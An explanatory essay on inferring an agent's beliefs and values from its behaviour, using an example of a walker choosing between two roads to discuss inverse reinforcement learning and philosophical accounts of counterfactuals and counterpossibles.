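# Reasoning about behaviour never observed, and why inferring beliefs and values depends on it

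## Observed behaviour and the behaviour an observer must guess

Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour means using what an agent did to work out what it thinks is true and what it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Economists do this when they estimate from car sales how much buyers care about price, biologists do it with animals, and since 2000 a branch of machine learning called inverse reinforcement learning has tried to do it by algorithm. The observer always starts from a record of what the agent did in situations that actually came up, but the conclusion also covers situations the observer has never seen. For example, saying that a driver cares more about safety than about speed implies something about how she would drive on roads where nobody has watched her, which no record of her past trips contains.

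Ana walks to her office every weekday. At her gate she can turn left onto a short road, which takes ten minutes, or right onto a long road, which takes twenty and passes a café. A neighbour has watched her for a year, about 250 mornings, and she has turned left every time.

She may want to get to work quickly. She may dislike the café enough to walk much further to avoid it, and care little about the time. She may love coffee and be willing to spend ten minutes on it, but not know that the café is there. Or she may turn left out of habit, without weighing anything. A real Ana could be a mixture of these, but the pure cases are enough to show the problem. Under each explanation, she turns left on all 250 mornings, so another year of watching won't help the neighbour tell them apart if the mornings stay the same.

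The explanations lead to different predictions once something changes. The short road might close, so that Ana had to choose between the long road and a half-hour walk along the canal, which doesn't pass the café. A colleague might tell her about the café. Or the council might rebuild the junction so that left now led onto the long road and right onto the short one.

| Why Ana turns left | The short road closes | A colleague tells her about the café | The turnings swap destinations |
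|---|---|---|---|
| She wants speed | Long road | No change | Turns right |
| She dislikes the café | Canal | No change | Turns right |
| She doesn't know of the café | Long road, where she finds the café | Switches to the long road | Turns right |
| Habit | Unclear | No change | Turns left, past the café |

No single change distinguishes all the cases. The colleague's news singles out ignorance, the swap singles out habit, and the closure separates a liking for speed from a dislike of the café. One entry is "unclear" because a habit of turning left includes no rule for a closed road, so a neighbour who explains Ana's behaviour by habit has to assume something more to predict what she would do.

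Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is a strategy for predicting it, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. If he is right, the entries in the table are a large part of what the explanations of Ana mean. He cautions that one could also ascribe to a lectern a desire to stay where it is and correctly predict that it will stay put, but the ascription adds no predictive power because everyone already knew it would.

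Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate the same idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold brings food shortages. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes. Bellot et al. also prove that, for agents that satisfy certain assumptions, past behaviour narrows down what they might do in a new environment but does not, in general, determine it.

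### The formal version

Researchers who want to do the inference by calculation usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. In the version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, its ingredients are:

- a set of situations, or states $s$ (at the gate, on the short road, on the long road, at the office);
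- a set of acts $a$ (turn left, turn right, keep walking);
- transition probabilities $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that situation $s'$ comes next if the agent takes act $a$ in situation $s$;
- a probability for each starting situation (Ana always starts at the gate);
- a reward function $R(s, a)$, which puts a number on each act in each situation and stands for what the agent values;
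- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present situation and act. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next situation as well. This makes no difference while the roads stay the same, because one can average the reward over the situations each act might lead to. It matters after the swap, because a reward for turning left and a reward for being on the short road no longer favour the same turn.

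A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives, for every situation, the probability of each act. "Every" includes situations that never arise, so Ana's policy has an entry for the morning on which the short road closes. The value of an act is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that act once and then acting as well as possible:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

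The right turn at the gate has a value too, although Ana has never made it.

To connect value to behaviour, the observer needs an assumption about how the agent chooses. The simplest is that it always takes an act of highest value. People make mistakes, though, so a common alternative is the Boltzmann rule, on which the probability of an act rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

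The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. Suppose Ana wants to arrive quickly, each minute of walking reduces her reward by one unit, and discounting is negligible over twenty minutes. Turning left is then worth −10 and turning right −20. With $\beta = 0.1$ she turns right on about 27% of mornings, with $\beta = 0.5$ on about one morning in 150, and with $\beta = 1$ on about one in 22,000. A year of only left turns almost rules out $\beta = 0.1$. It is compatible with $\beta = 0.5$, which would produce such a year nearly one time in five, and it does not distinguish $\beta = 1$ from a fixed rule of always turning left.

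Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists reached a formula of the same shape from a different assumption. The economists assume that Ana always takes the best act, but that some of her reasons vary from morning to morning and are hidden from the observer. They would therefore treat a rare right turn as a good decision with a hidden reason, rather than as a slip, as the first account does. The two traditions can also differ in how they calculate $Q$.

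Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's more general statement, an observer sees a policy computed from an unknown reward function and tries to recover a reward function as close as possible to the original. Usually many reward functions fit the same policy.

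Formal results about which rewards fit a given policy tend to assume more information than any record of behaviour contains, because a policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation in the model. The first two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning take the entire policy as input. Only the third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all an observer has.

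Much of the interest in IRL comes from questions about changed conditions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists among IRL's uses evaluating policies other than the observed one, and evaluating interventions that change which acts are available or where acts lead. Closing Ana's road changes the available acts, and swapping the turnings changes where they lead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so no record showed how Danes buy cars under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated what they would do under others. From these predicted purchases, they concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better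 off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

### Three kinds of unseen behaviour

Some behaviour is missing from the record because the situation never came up. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses "support" for both the situations and the pairs of situation and act that a policy reaches with probability above zero. Here, "support" without a qualifier means the situations. More data of the same kind doesn't help outside the support, because even an infinite record would contain no sample from there. The gate on a morning when the short road is closed is outside Ana's support.

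Lazzati and colleagues argue that what the expert would do in unreached situations is irrelevant if the aim is to train a machine that does as well as the expert from the same starting point. A machine that copies the expert inside the support will never reach those situations either. Skalse and Abate similarly note that a policy can earn the highest possible expected return while acting badly in situations it visits with probability zero. Both points hold only if the environment stays the same. A road closure puts Ana in a situation where her past conduct doesn't show what she would do, and a reward function chosen because it fits that conduct may be wrong there.

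A different gap concerns acts the agent never took in situations it did meet. Ana has stood at her gate 250 times and never turned right. The neighbour knows a lot about her behaviour there, and given an assumption such as the Boltzmann rule, her never turning right is evidence about what she values. But he hasn't observed where a right turn would have taken her on any of those mornings.

Other acts are impossible for the agent because of how it works. Suppose a delivery robot at the gate runs a program that compares the lengths of the two roads and takes the shorter. Because the left road is shorter, no run of the program includes a right turn. Assuming perfect rationality has much the same effect on a model of Ana. As Rawat and Rust explain, an optimal policy generally picks one act with certainty and gives every other act probability zero, so a single recorded right turn would contradict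 the model. The Boltzmann rule avoids this by giving every available act some probability, but that is a modelling choice and doesn't change the robot's program. An engineer who says that the robot turned left because turning right would have taken longer is describing an act that the program excludes, and whether such a statement makes sense is a problem for the logic of conditionals.

Ana's left turns and the robot's look the same from outside. An observer can't tell from a record of behaviour alone whether an agent chose not to turn right or was never able to, because that depends on how the agent works internally.

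### What Ana would do, and what would follow

We have used two kinds of conditional so far. A conditional about behaviour states what the agent would do if its situation were different, as in "If the short road closed, Ana would take the long one." A conditional about outcomes states what would follow if the agent took a certain action, including one it doesn't take, as in "If Ana turned right, she would arrive ten minutes later." In the formal version, the policy represents the conditionals about behaviour, and the transition probabilities represent the conditionals about outcomes.

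The neighbour has to assume something about what would result from each turn before he can interpret even the behaviour he has seen. He takes the left turns as a sign that Ana wants speed, which makes sense only if the right turn is slower. If the short road had a level crossing that held walkers up for a quarter of an hour every morning, and Ana knew it, the same 250 left turns would count against speed as her motive. Her knowledge matters because her choice depends on what she thinks would follow from each turn. The Ana who has never heard of the café turns left because of a false belief about what the long road offers.

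He also needs conditionals about behaviour, because he could know what would follow from each turn without knowing what Ana wants. If he knew only her policy, he could say which way she would turn in every situation but not what she wanted, since the same turn can serve opposite goals depending on where it leads.

In IRL, researchers often assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, and so knows how likely each outcome would be if the agent took a given action. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

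Estimating them from the agent's own record is difficult. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a task close to Ana's. A short route to a goal runs through a corridor beside lava, and a longer route is safe. Wind blows through the corridor, and when it blows the wrong way, a step forward ends in the lava. The expert sees the wind, steps forward only when it is favourable, and pauses otherwise. A learner who sees the expert's moves but not the wind finds that steps forward almost always end well, and so overrates stepping forward.

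The error is to confuse what happened when the expert stepped forward with what would have happened if the expert had stepped forward regardless of the wind. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues ask what the next situation would have been if the expert had chosen $a$, given that the expert actually chose $a'$. The data give the answer when $a$ and $a'$ are the same. When they differ, the answers are "free parameters", meaning that without further assumptions, any value fits the data equally well. For example, if the expert stepped forward at some spot 70% of the time, always safely, then the chance that stepping forward there every time would be safe could be anything from 70% to 100%, because the data don't show what would have happened the other 30% of the time.

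The same arithmetic helps the neighbour much less. Ana turns right 0% of the time, so her record puts no limits on where a right turn would lead or how long it would take. He has to find that out from a map, by walking the long road himself, or by timing other people who turn right, though they may have their own reasons for the mornings they pick.

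## Conditionals whose antecedent is false

On one of the 250 mornings, Ana left her gate at 8:45, took the short road and reached the office at 8:57, three minutes early. Her neighbour remarks that if she had taken the long road, she would have been late. The "if" part of his sentence is its antecedent, and the rest is its consequent. The antecedent is false, because Ana took the short road. Philosophers call such a sentence a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be the case if its false antecedent were true. Most people would accept the neighbour's remark, but it is hard to say what makes it true, since Ana didn't walk the long road that morning.

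### Two readings that fail

In elementary logic, "if" is the material conditional, which makes "if A, then C" false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. The neighbour's remark is then true merely because Ana didn't take the long road, but so is "if Ana had taken the long road, she would have been an hour early."

A different truth table wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about Janis Joplin, who died in 1970. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given what she thought of consumerism. In both sentences the antecedent and the consequent are false, so any rule based only on the truth or falsity of the parts must give both sentences the same truth value.

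A more promising idea is to ask how probable the consequent is given the antecedent:

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } C)}{P(A)}$$

The philosopher Ernest Adams proposed in 1965 that this number measures how far a speaker is entitled to assert "if A, then C." His proposal suits conditionals about what did happen, such as "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." Everyone knows that somebody killed Kennedy, so if it wasn't Oswald, it was almost certainly someone else. But the same evidence doesn't establish that "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Someone who thinks that Oswald acted alone, with nobody waiting to take his place, will reject that claim.

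Ana's morning gives a similar pair of conditionals. A colleague who saw her arrive at 8:57 but doesn't know which way she came can safely say that if she took the long road, she was on time anyway. He can also believe that if she had taken the long road, she would have been late. The formula also gives no answer when the antecedent has probability zero.

Adams saw the difficulty and suggested using the probabilities that the speaker had before learning that the antecedent was false. But suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems plainly true, even though the chance of winning was only a half when you declined. Dorothy Edgington therefore let the speaker also use later facts, such as how the coin landed, provided that they don't causally depend on the antecedent. Her version gives the right result for the coin, but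 it relies on causation as well as probability.

### Which facts to hold fixed

The neighbour assumes that Ana would still have left at 8:45, that the long road would still have taken about twenty minutes, and that she would have walked. If he adds to the antecedent that she cycled, his conclusion no longer follows. In 1947 Nelson Goodman made the same point with the example of a match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true, while "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false.

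Goodman's problem is which facts to keep. The neighbour has to give up the fact that Ana took the short road. He also has to give up her arrival at 8:57, even though it is logically consistent with her taking the long road. If he kept it, along with the length of the road and her usual pace, he would have to conclude that she would have left home earlier.

Chateaubriand (2011) describes Goodman's attempt at a rule, which keeps a background fact only if it is "cotenable" with the antecedent, meaning it is not the case that the fact would have been false if the antecedent had been true. The rule is circular, because to decide whether to keep the arrival time, the neighbour must already know whether Ana would have arrived at some other time if she had taken the long road, which is the question he started with.

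### Nearest possible worlds

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, defends an account that he and Robert Stalnaker had developed at about the same time. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A counterfactual is true if some world where the antecedent and the consequent both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where the antecedent holds and the consequent doesn't. (If no possible world makes the antecedent true, the account counts the counterfactual as true by default.)

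This explains why adding to the antecedent can change whether a conditional is true. In the nearest worlds where Ana takes the long road, she walks, as she always does, and is late. Worlds where she cycles along it are further away, and they affect only conditionals that mention the bicycle.

Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about whether several possible worlds can tie as the nearest to the actual one. Suppose Ana did not toss a coin at the gate. Stalnaker assumed a single nearest world in which she did, so either "if she had tossed it, it would have landed heads" or "if she had tossed it, it would not have landed heads" is true, even if nobody could find out which. Lewis allowed several equally near worlds, some with heads and some with tails, in which case both sentences are false.

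Everything now depends on what counts as similar. Lewis had first appealed to the everyday notion of overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." It may well be true. Yet a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire fails looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by missiles. Lewis replied that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals isn't the everyday kind, and he ranked its ingredients:

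1. avoid large, widespread breaches of the actual laws of nature;
2. make the stretch of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible;
3. avoid even small, local breaches of law;
4. give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in things people care about.

Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly match either at all times or at none. A world where Ana turns right without any breach of law would therefore differ from ours throughout its past. Lewis ranks as closer to ours a world whose past matches exactly until shortly before 8:45, when a few neurons fire differently in a small breach of law. The laws hold from then on, and Ana is late. A second small breach could put her in the office by 8:57, but the match with the actual morning would be only approximate, because her footprints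 would still be on the long road.

Lewis openly chose his ranking to fit counterfactuals that people already accept, so it is a poor guide in disputed cases. It also has trouble with an easy case, the coin that landed heads. The coin landed after the bet was refused, so the ranking gives no clear reason to hold the result fixed when supposing the bet was accepted, but people do hold it fixed. Lewis acknowledged that such cases come out differently and wrote that he would like to know why.

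### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity with a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable is produced by others. Here is one for Ana. It supposes that she likes to be quick, but that the only postbox is on the long road, so she goes that way when she has a letter to post and leaves home fifteen minutes earlier. Two background variables come from outside the model: $E$ is 1 if she has a letter and 0 if she doesn't, and $k$ says how slow she is that morning, with 1 as her normal pace. The equations are

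$$D = 45 - 15E \qquad R = 10 + 10E \qquad A = D + kR$$

where $D$ is the time she leaves, in minutes past eight, $R$ is the length of her road in minutes at normal pace, and $A$ is the time she arrives, also in minutes past eight. She is late if $A$ is more than 60. Each equation runs one way only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left.

On the morning in question, $D = 45$, $R = 10$ and $A = 57$. Pearl's procedure has three steps, which Park, Yang and Icard call abduction, action and prediction (*Counterfactual spaces*, 2026).

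1. Infer the background from what happened. Ana left at 8:45, so $E = 0$. Twelve minutes on a ten-minute road means that $k = 1.2$.
2. Change the antecedent. Delete the equation for $R$ and put $R = 20$ in its place, leaving the other equations alone.
3. Compute the result. $D$ is still 45, so $A = 45 + 1.2 \times 20 = 69$.

Ana would have arrived at 9:09, nine minutes late. At her normal pace, she would have arrived at 9:05. Inferring the background makes the conditional about this particular morning, when she was slow. If the evidence had been consistent with several values of $k$, the neighbour would have used their probabilities to calculate a probability for each arrival time.

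He can also work out from the equations what to hold fixed. He keeps the time she left, which doesn't depend on which road she takes, and changes the time she arrived, which does. The method gives the right answer about the bet on heads too, because how the coin lands doesn't depend on whether anyone bets. But it doesn't fully solve Goodman's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers read each equation as a basic counterfactual, while Pearl reads it as a mechanism or law. On the first reading, the method derives complicated counterfactuals from simple ones without explaining the simple ones. On either reading, someone has to supply the right equations.

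Park and colleagues add that the usual framework doesn't suit every system, because it normally rules out loops of cause and effect and assumes that nothing inside the model affects the background. An economist who models supply and demand can't expect to have included every variable that both affects them and is affected by them.

### Reasoning back from the act to its cause

In the calculation, Ana takes the long road with no letter to post. A friend of hers might object that she never does that. "If she had taken the long road," he says, "it would have been because she had a letter to post, so she would have left at 8:30 and been on time." He keeps all three equations and the slow pace, and changes $E$ to 1 so that $R$ comes out as 20. Then $D = 30$ and $A = 30 + 24 = 54$, so Ana reaches the office at 8:54. He and the neighbour agree about how Ana behaves and what happened that morning,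 but they reach opposite conclusions.

Lewis calls the friend's kind of argument backtracking. His example, borrowed from P. B. Downing, concerns Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thinks counterfactuals are vague enough for both arguments to be acceptable, each in its own context. People usually resolve the vagueness by holding the past fixed, and the second argument then fails. When English speakers instead let the past differ, they often signal it with the phrase "would have to have been."

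Pearl's procedure forbids backtracking because deleting the equation for $R$ cuts the link from the letter to the road. This is useful in practice because when Ana is standing at the gate at 8:45 with no letter, turning right can't make it true that she left at 8:30. If she reasoned as her friend does, she would take the long road, expecting to get to work on time, and be late. Lewis also cites Jonathan Bennett's point that counterfactuals would be useless if they allowed much backtracking, since people know far too little to work out how the whole past would have differed.

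Philosophers dispute whether Lewis's own theory excludes backtracking. Lewis argued that it does, because a small breach of law is enough to make a world diverge from the actual course of events, but it would take an enormous breach to erase every trace of the divergence and return the world to exactly that course. Elga replied in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis fails to exclude backtracking in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes.

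An observer who infers motives from acts has a reason to keep the link between an act and its causes, which Pearl cuts. If the neighbour saw Ana turn right, he could infer that she had a letter, but only if she turned of her own accord and not because a police officer ordered her to. Pearl's deletion treats her act like one done under orders, so it removes the information the neighbour wants. Park and colleagues draw this contrast with a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Whether the student would have passed if *forced* to attend is a different question from whether the student would have passed if *observed* to attend, since a student who chooses to attend may also differ in other ways. They argue that a theory of counterfactuals needn't involve interventions at all.

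Eric Hiddleston's example of a cannon supports them. Lighting the cannon causes both a flash and a bang, and nobody has lit it. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true. Under Pearl's procedure the sentence is false, because the procedure adds the flash but leaves the cannon unlit. People accept the sentence because they take the flash as a sign that someone lit the cannon, much as the neighbour would take a right turn as a sign of a letter.

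Not every inference from act to motive needs a backtracking counterfactual. When Ana has turned left, the neighbour can use Bayes' rule to compare how probable a left turn would be if she wanted speed with how probable it would be if she had a letter. The Boltzmann rule supplies these probabilities, which run forwards, from motive to act. Backtracking is needed when he asks what an act she didn't take would have shown. Even then, he can usually replace the counterfactual with the conditional probability that Ana has a letter given that she turns right. This seems safer, because nobody will mistake it for a claim about what turning right would cause. The cannon example still counts against Pearl's procedure as a full account of what English counterfactuals mean.

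Conditionals about outcomes should be read causally. To find the value of a right turn, the neighbour needs to know what would happen if Ana turned right, whatever her reasons. Suppose he had years of records that included mornings when she took the long road. On those mornings she would always have left at 8:30, and she would have been late only when $k$ was above 1.5. If he used them to predict what would happen if she turned right at 8:45, he would make the same mistake as the learner who couldn't see the wind in Huang and colleagues' lava corridor.

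Conditionals about behaviour usually call for the causal reading too, but here the observer changes Ana's situation and leaves the link from motive to act in place. To say what she would do if she had a letter, he sets $E = 1$ and computes $R$ from its equation, which gives the long road. To say what she would do if the short road closed, he changes the roads and keeps her wants as they are. On a backtracking reading, he might reason that the council closes the road only in heavy snow, so it would have snowed, and Ana would therefore have stayed at home. That could be a good guess about a morning when he hears that the road is closed, but it doesn't tell him how she would respond to the closure itself.

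### Testing a claim about something that never happened

One might object that the neighbour's remark can't be tested, because Ana took the short road that morning and nobody can now observe her taking the long one instead. Willard Van Orman Quine doubted that all counterfactuals have settled truth values. He compared "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" with "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French," and suggested that no state of the world could decide between them. Lewis took these examples to show that context helps to determine what a counterfactual means. That explains how people can use such sentences, but it doesn't provide a way to test them.

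The usual reply is that a counterfactual follows from a model, which one can test on other cases. The neighbour can time himself on the long road, check when Ana's office opens and measure how much her pace varies. If the equation for $A$ passes these tests, he has good grounds for saying that she would have been late. Engineers reason the same way when they say that a bridge would have collapsed under a load it never carried.

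A model can fit the record without supporting claims about what would have happened under other conditions. Roderick Chisholm contrasted the law that all gold is malleable with the generalisation that every Canadian parent of quintuplets in the first half of the twentieth century was named Dionne. Both are true. The law supports the claim that if a piece of metal were gold, it would be malleable, but nobody concludes that if Jones, a Canadian, had had quintuplets then, he would have been named Dionne. "Ana turns left every morning" fits the record and could be either kind of generalisation. To find out which, someone has to change the conditions, for example by giving her a letter to post, and see whether she still turns left.

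That test would bear on the equation for $R$, which has less support than the equation for $A$. Anyone can check the equation for $A$ by walking the long road, but the equation for $R$ describes what Ana does with a letter, and $E$ was 0 every morning in the neighbour's year of records. He could watch other people with letters, but he would have to assume that Ana resembles them.

Some counterfactuals about a single occasion can't be determined even when every general claim has passed its tests. Suppose $k$ is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, each on a third of mornings. In one model, Ana's slowness comes from tiredness, so it would have been the same on either road. In another, it comes from ice and traffic, which vary separately on the two roads with the same probabilities. Someone who sent her out at 8:45 along a road picked at random each day would see the same pattern of arrival times under both models.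 She would arrive at 8:53, 8:55 or 8:57 on short-road days, and at 9:01, 9:05 or 9:09 on long-road days, with the three times equally likely in each case.

The two models give different answers for the morning when Ana arrived at 8:57. If she was tired, she would certainly have arrived at 9:09 by the long road. If the short road was icy, 9:01, 9:05 and 9:09 are equally likely. "She would have been late" is true in both models, but "she would have been more than five minutes late" is certain in the first and has a probability of one in three in the second. Comparing the two roads day by day can't show which model is right, because Ana never walks both on the same morning. Recording her pace or the ice might show this, but the same question would arise for any variation still unexplained. In Park and colleagues' approach, the modeller has to specify how much the actual and imagined occasions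 share, from nothing to everything. In the usual structural causal model they share every background value by definition, so a modeller who gives Ana one slowness for both roads has already assumed that she would have arrived at 9:09.

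## Conditionals whose antecedent is impossible

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true. Ana could have taken the long road on the morning her neighbour was talking about, but the delivery robot at the same gate could not, because its program always takes the shorter of the two roads. An engineer might still say, "if the robot had turned right, it would have arrived ten minutes later", which sounds like the neighbour's remark about Ana. If she means that this same program, given these two lengths, chose the longer road, her antecedent is false in every possible world.

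The antecedent has to be objectively impossible, not just inconsistent with something the speaker knows. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished." Anyone who considers the antecedent knows it is false, because considering it is thinking. But the universe could have stayed lifeless, so the antecedent is possible and the sentence is an ordinary false counterfactual.

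### The case for calling them all true

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which means constructing, with ruler and compass alone, a square of exactly the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can. Daniel Nolan used Hobbes's attempt to build a pair of sentences that the whole debate now turns on:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.
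- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.

Most people call the first false and the second true, since the children would never have heard about it. The nearest-world account of Stalnaker and Lewis makes both true by default, because there is no possible world in which Hobbes squares the circle. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true.

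One of Williamson's arguments for vacuism starts from the premise that if A could not be true without C, then C would be true if A were. An impossible A could not be true at all, so it could not be true without C, whatever C is. Every counterfactual with an impossible A as its antecedent is therefore true.

Lewis had a separate argument that counterfactuals with self-contradictory antecedents are all true. He thought a counterfactual should be true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Suppose it is raining and not raining. Then it is raining, so either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. Logicians call the rule that a contradiction implies everything the principle of explosion, and it also causes trouble for programs.

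Williamson also argues from pairs of names like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both name the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, because the sentence is about the planet, not its name. Vacuism's critics usually have to say that swapping the names can turn a true counterpossible into a false one. Williamson finds it hard to believe that "if" works one way for possible antecedents and another way for impossible ones, especially since speakers often can't tell which kind they have.

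His best evidence comes from mathematics, in a proof that there is no largest prime. If $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would be prime, because dividing it by any number from 2 to $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. But if $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would also be composite, because it is larger than $p$. So if $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would be both prime and composite, which is absurd. All three conditionals are counterpossibles, and a good theory should make them true. If a theory made counterpossibles false whenever their consequents were absurd, the third conditional would be false and the proof would fail.

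Counterpossibles can still be useful if vacuism is true, though its critics sometimes deny this. On Williamson's view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but a mathematician can't use it to prove the theorem until she has grounds for believing it. He compares it with "every golden mountain is a valley," which most logicians count as true because there are no golden mountains. That sentence sounds false to people who haven't studied logic, but those who study it learn to disregard the impression.

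Williamson thinks people judge a conditional by supposing the antecedent and then judging the consequent under that supposition. In the example of the sick children, they picture Hobbes at his desk, ask whether the children care, decide that they don't, and reject the conditional that says they would. They do this without considering that what Hobbes is doing is impossible. Williamson thinks this procedure is a useful rule of thumb that fails in special cases, such as the prime-number proof. Under the supposition that $p$ is the largest prime, everyone rejects the claim that $p! + 1$ is both prime and composite, yet everyone accepts the conditional that if $p$ were the largest prime, $p! + 1$ would be both. Probability doesn't help here either, since one can't assign a sensible conditional probability given something that is true in no possible case.

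If Williamson is right, the problem extends beyond counterpossibles. As *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles? (2026)* explains, philosophers who trust such intuitions are fitting their theories to data that contain errors, and a theory that explains every intuition may be overfitted.

### Worlds where the impossible happens

Nolan's alternative keeps the nearest-world account but adds impossible worlds, in which impossible things are true. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the children would have cared" is then false by the same test as any other conditional, because the children know nothing about it in the nearest worlds where he does.

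Any rule can fail in an impossible world, including the rules of logic, so adding such worlds might undermine reasoning about ordinary counterfactuals. Nolan addresses this with the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which any possible world is nearer to the actual world than any impossible one. If an antecedent is possible, only possible worlds bear on the conditional's truth, and the usual logic applies.

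Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, use this condition to answer the argument from names. The rocket could have stayed on course, so the nearest worlds where it does are possible ones, and swapping the names doesn't change whether the conditional is true. Swapping fails only when the antecedent is impossible, and they think it should fail then. "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is trivially true, while "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" seems false to them. They also give up the rule that whatever follows logically from a counterfactual's consequent would also have been true. Keeping it would force them to say that if 2 both were and were not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining.

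Their reply on the largest prime appeals to context. People hold the rest of arithmetic fixed in a proof, so the three conditionals come out true, but they might give up some of it when discussing what the physical world would be like with a largest prime. Williamson replies that if context worked this way, a conclusion as absurd as "both prime and composite" should move listeners into a context where arithmetic no longer holds, but they instead find the argument convincing to the end.

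Suppose someone asks me what 5 + 7 is, and I say 11. "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum wrong" seems true, and "I would have got it right" seems false. Williamson argues that both are true. If 5 + 7 were 13, subtracting 1 from both sides would give 5 + 6 = 12, and doing so eleven more times would give 0 = 1. So if I gave 0 right answers, I also gave 1. Berto and colleagues object that this argument holds much more fixed than the argument that I was wrong, which needs only the question, my answer and the fact that 11 isn't 13. Williamson's argument also needs the rules for subtracting 1 from both sides, and it is odd to insist on those after supposing that addition works differently.

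This is a good reply, but it brings back Goodman's problem of deciding which facts to keep. In Ana's case, causation mostly settled that question, but arithmetic has no causes and effects to guide the choice.

Berto and colleagues also argue against a narrower version of the idea that a rule of thumb misleads people, in which people reject a counterfactual because they have accepted the opposite one. They point out that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both sound true. If the consequents are instead "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both sound false. A rule that only rejects one sentence because of the other can't produce either pattern. The broader procedure of supposing and then judging explains the rain example better, since someone who supposes a contradiction will accept each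 half of it, but it is less clear how they would judge the Tuesday example.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for evidence that doesn't depend on intuitions about odd sentences. Relative computability theory studies which unsolvable problems would become solvable if others were. The validity problem asks which sentences of standard logic are logically valid, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer this for every sentence. Nor can any algorithm solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Textbooks nevertheless teach, in effect, that

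- if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide halting (true);
- if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true (false).

Jenny argues that the shared antecedent is impossible, because algorithms are abstract objects that exist either necessarily or not at all. Vacuism would then make both conditionals true, and every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, leaving only the question of which problems are solvable.

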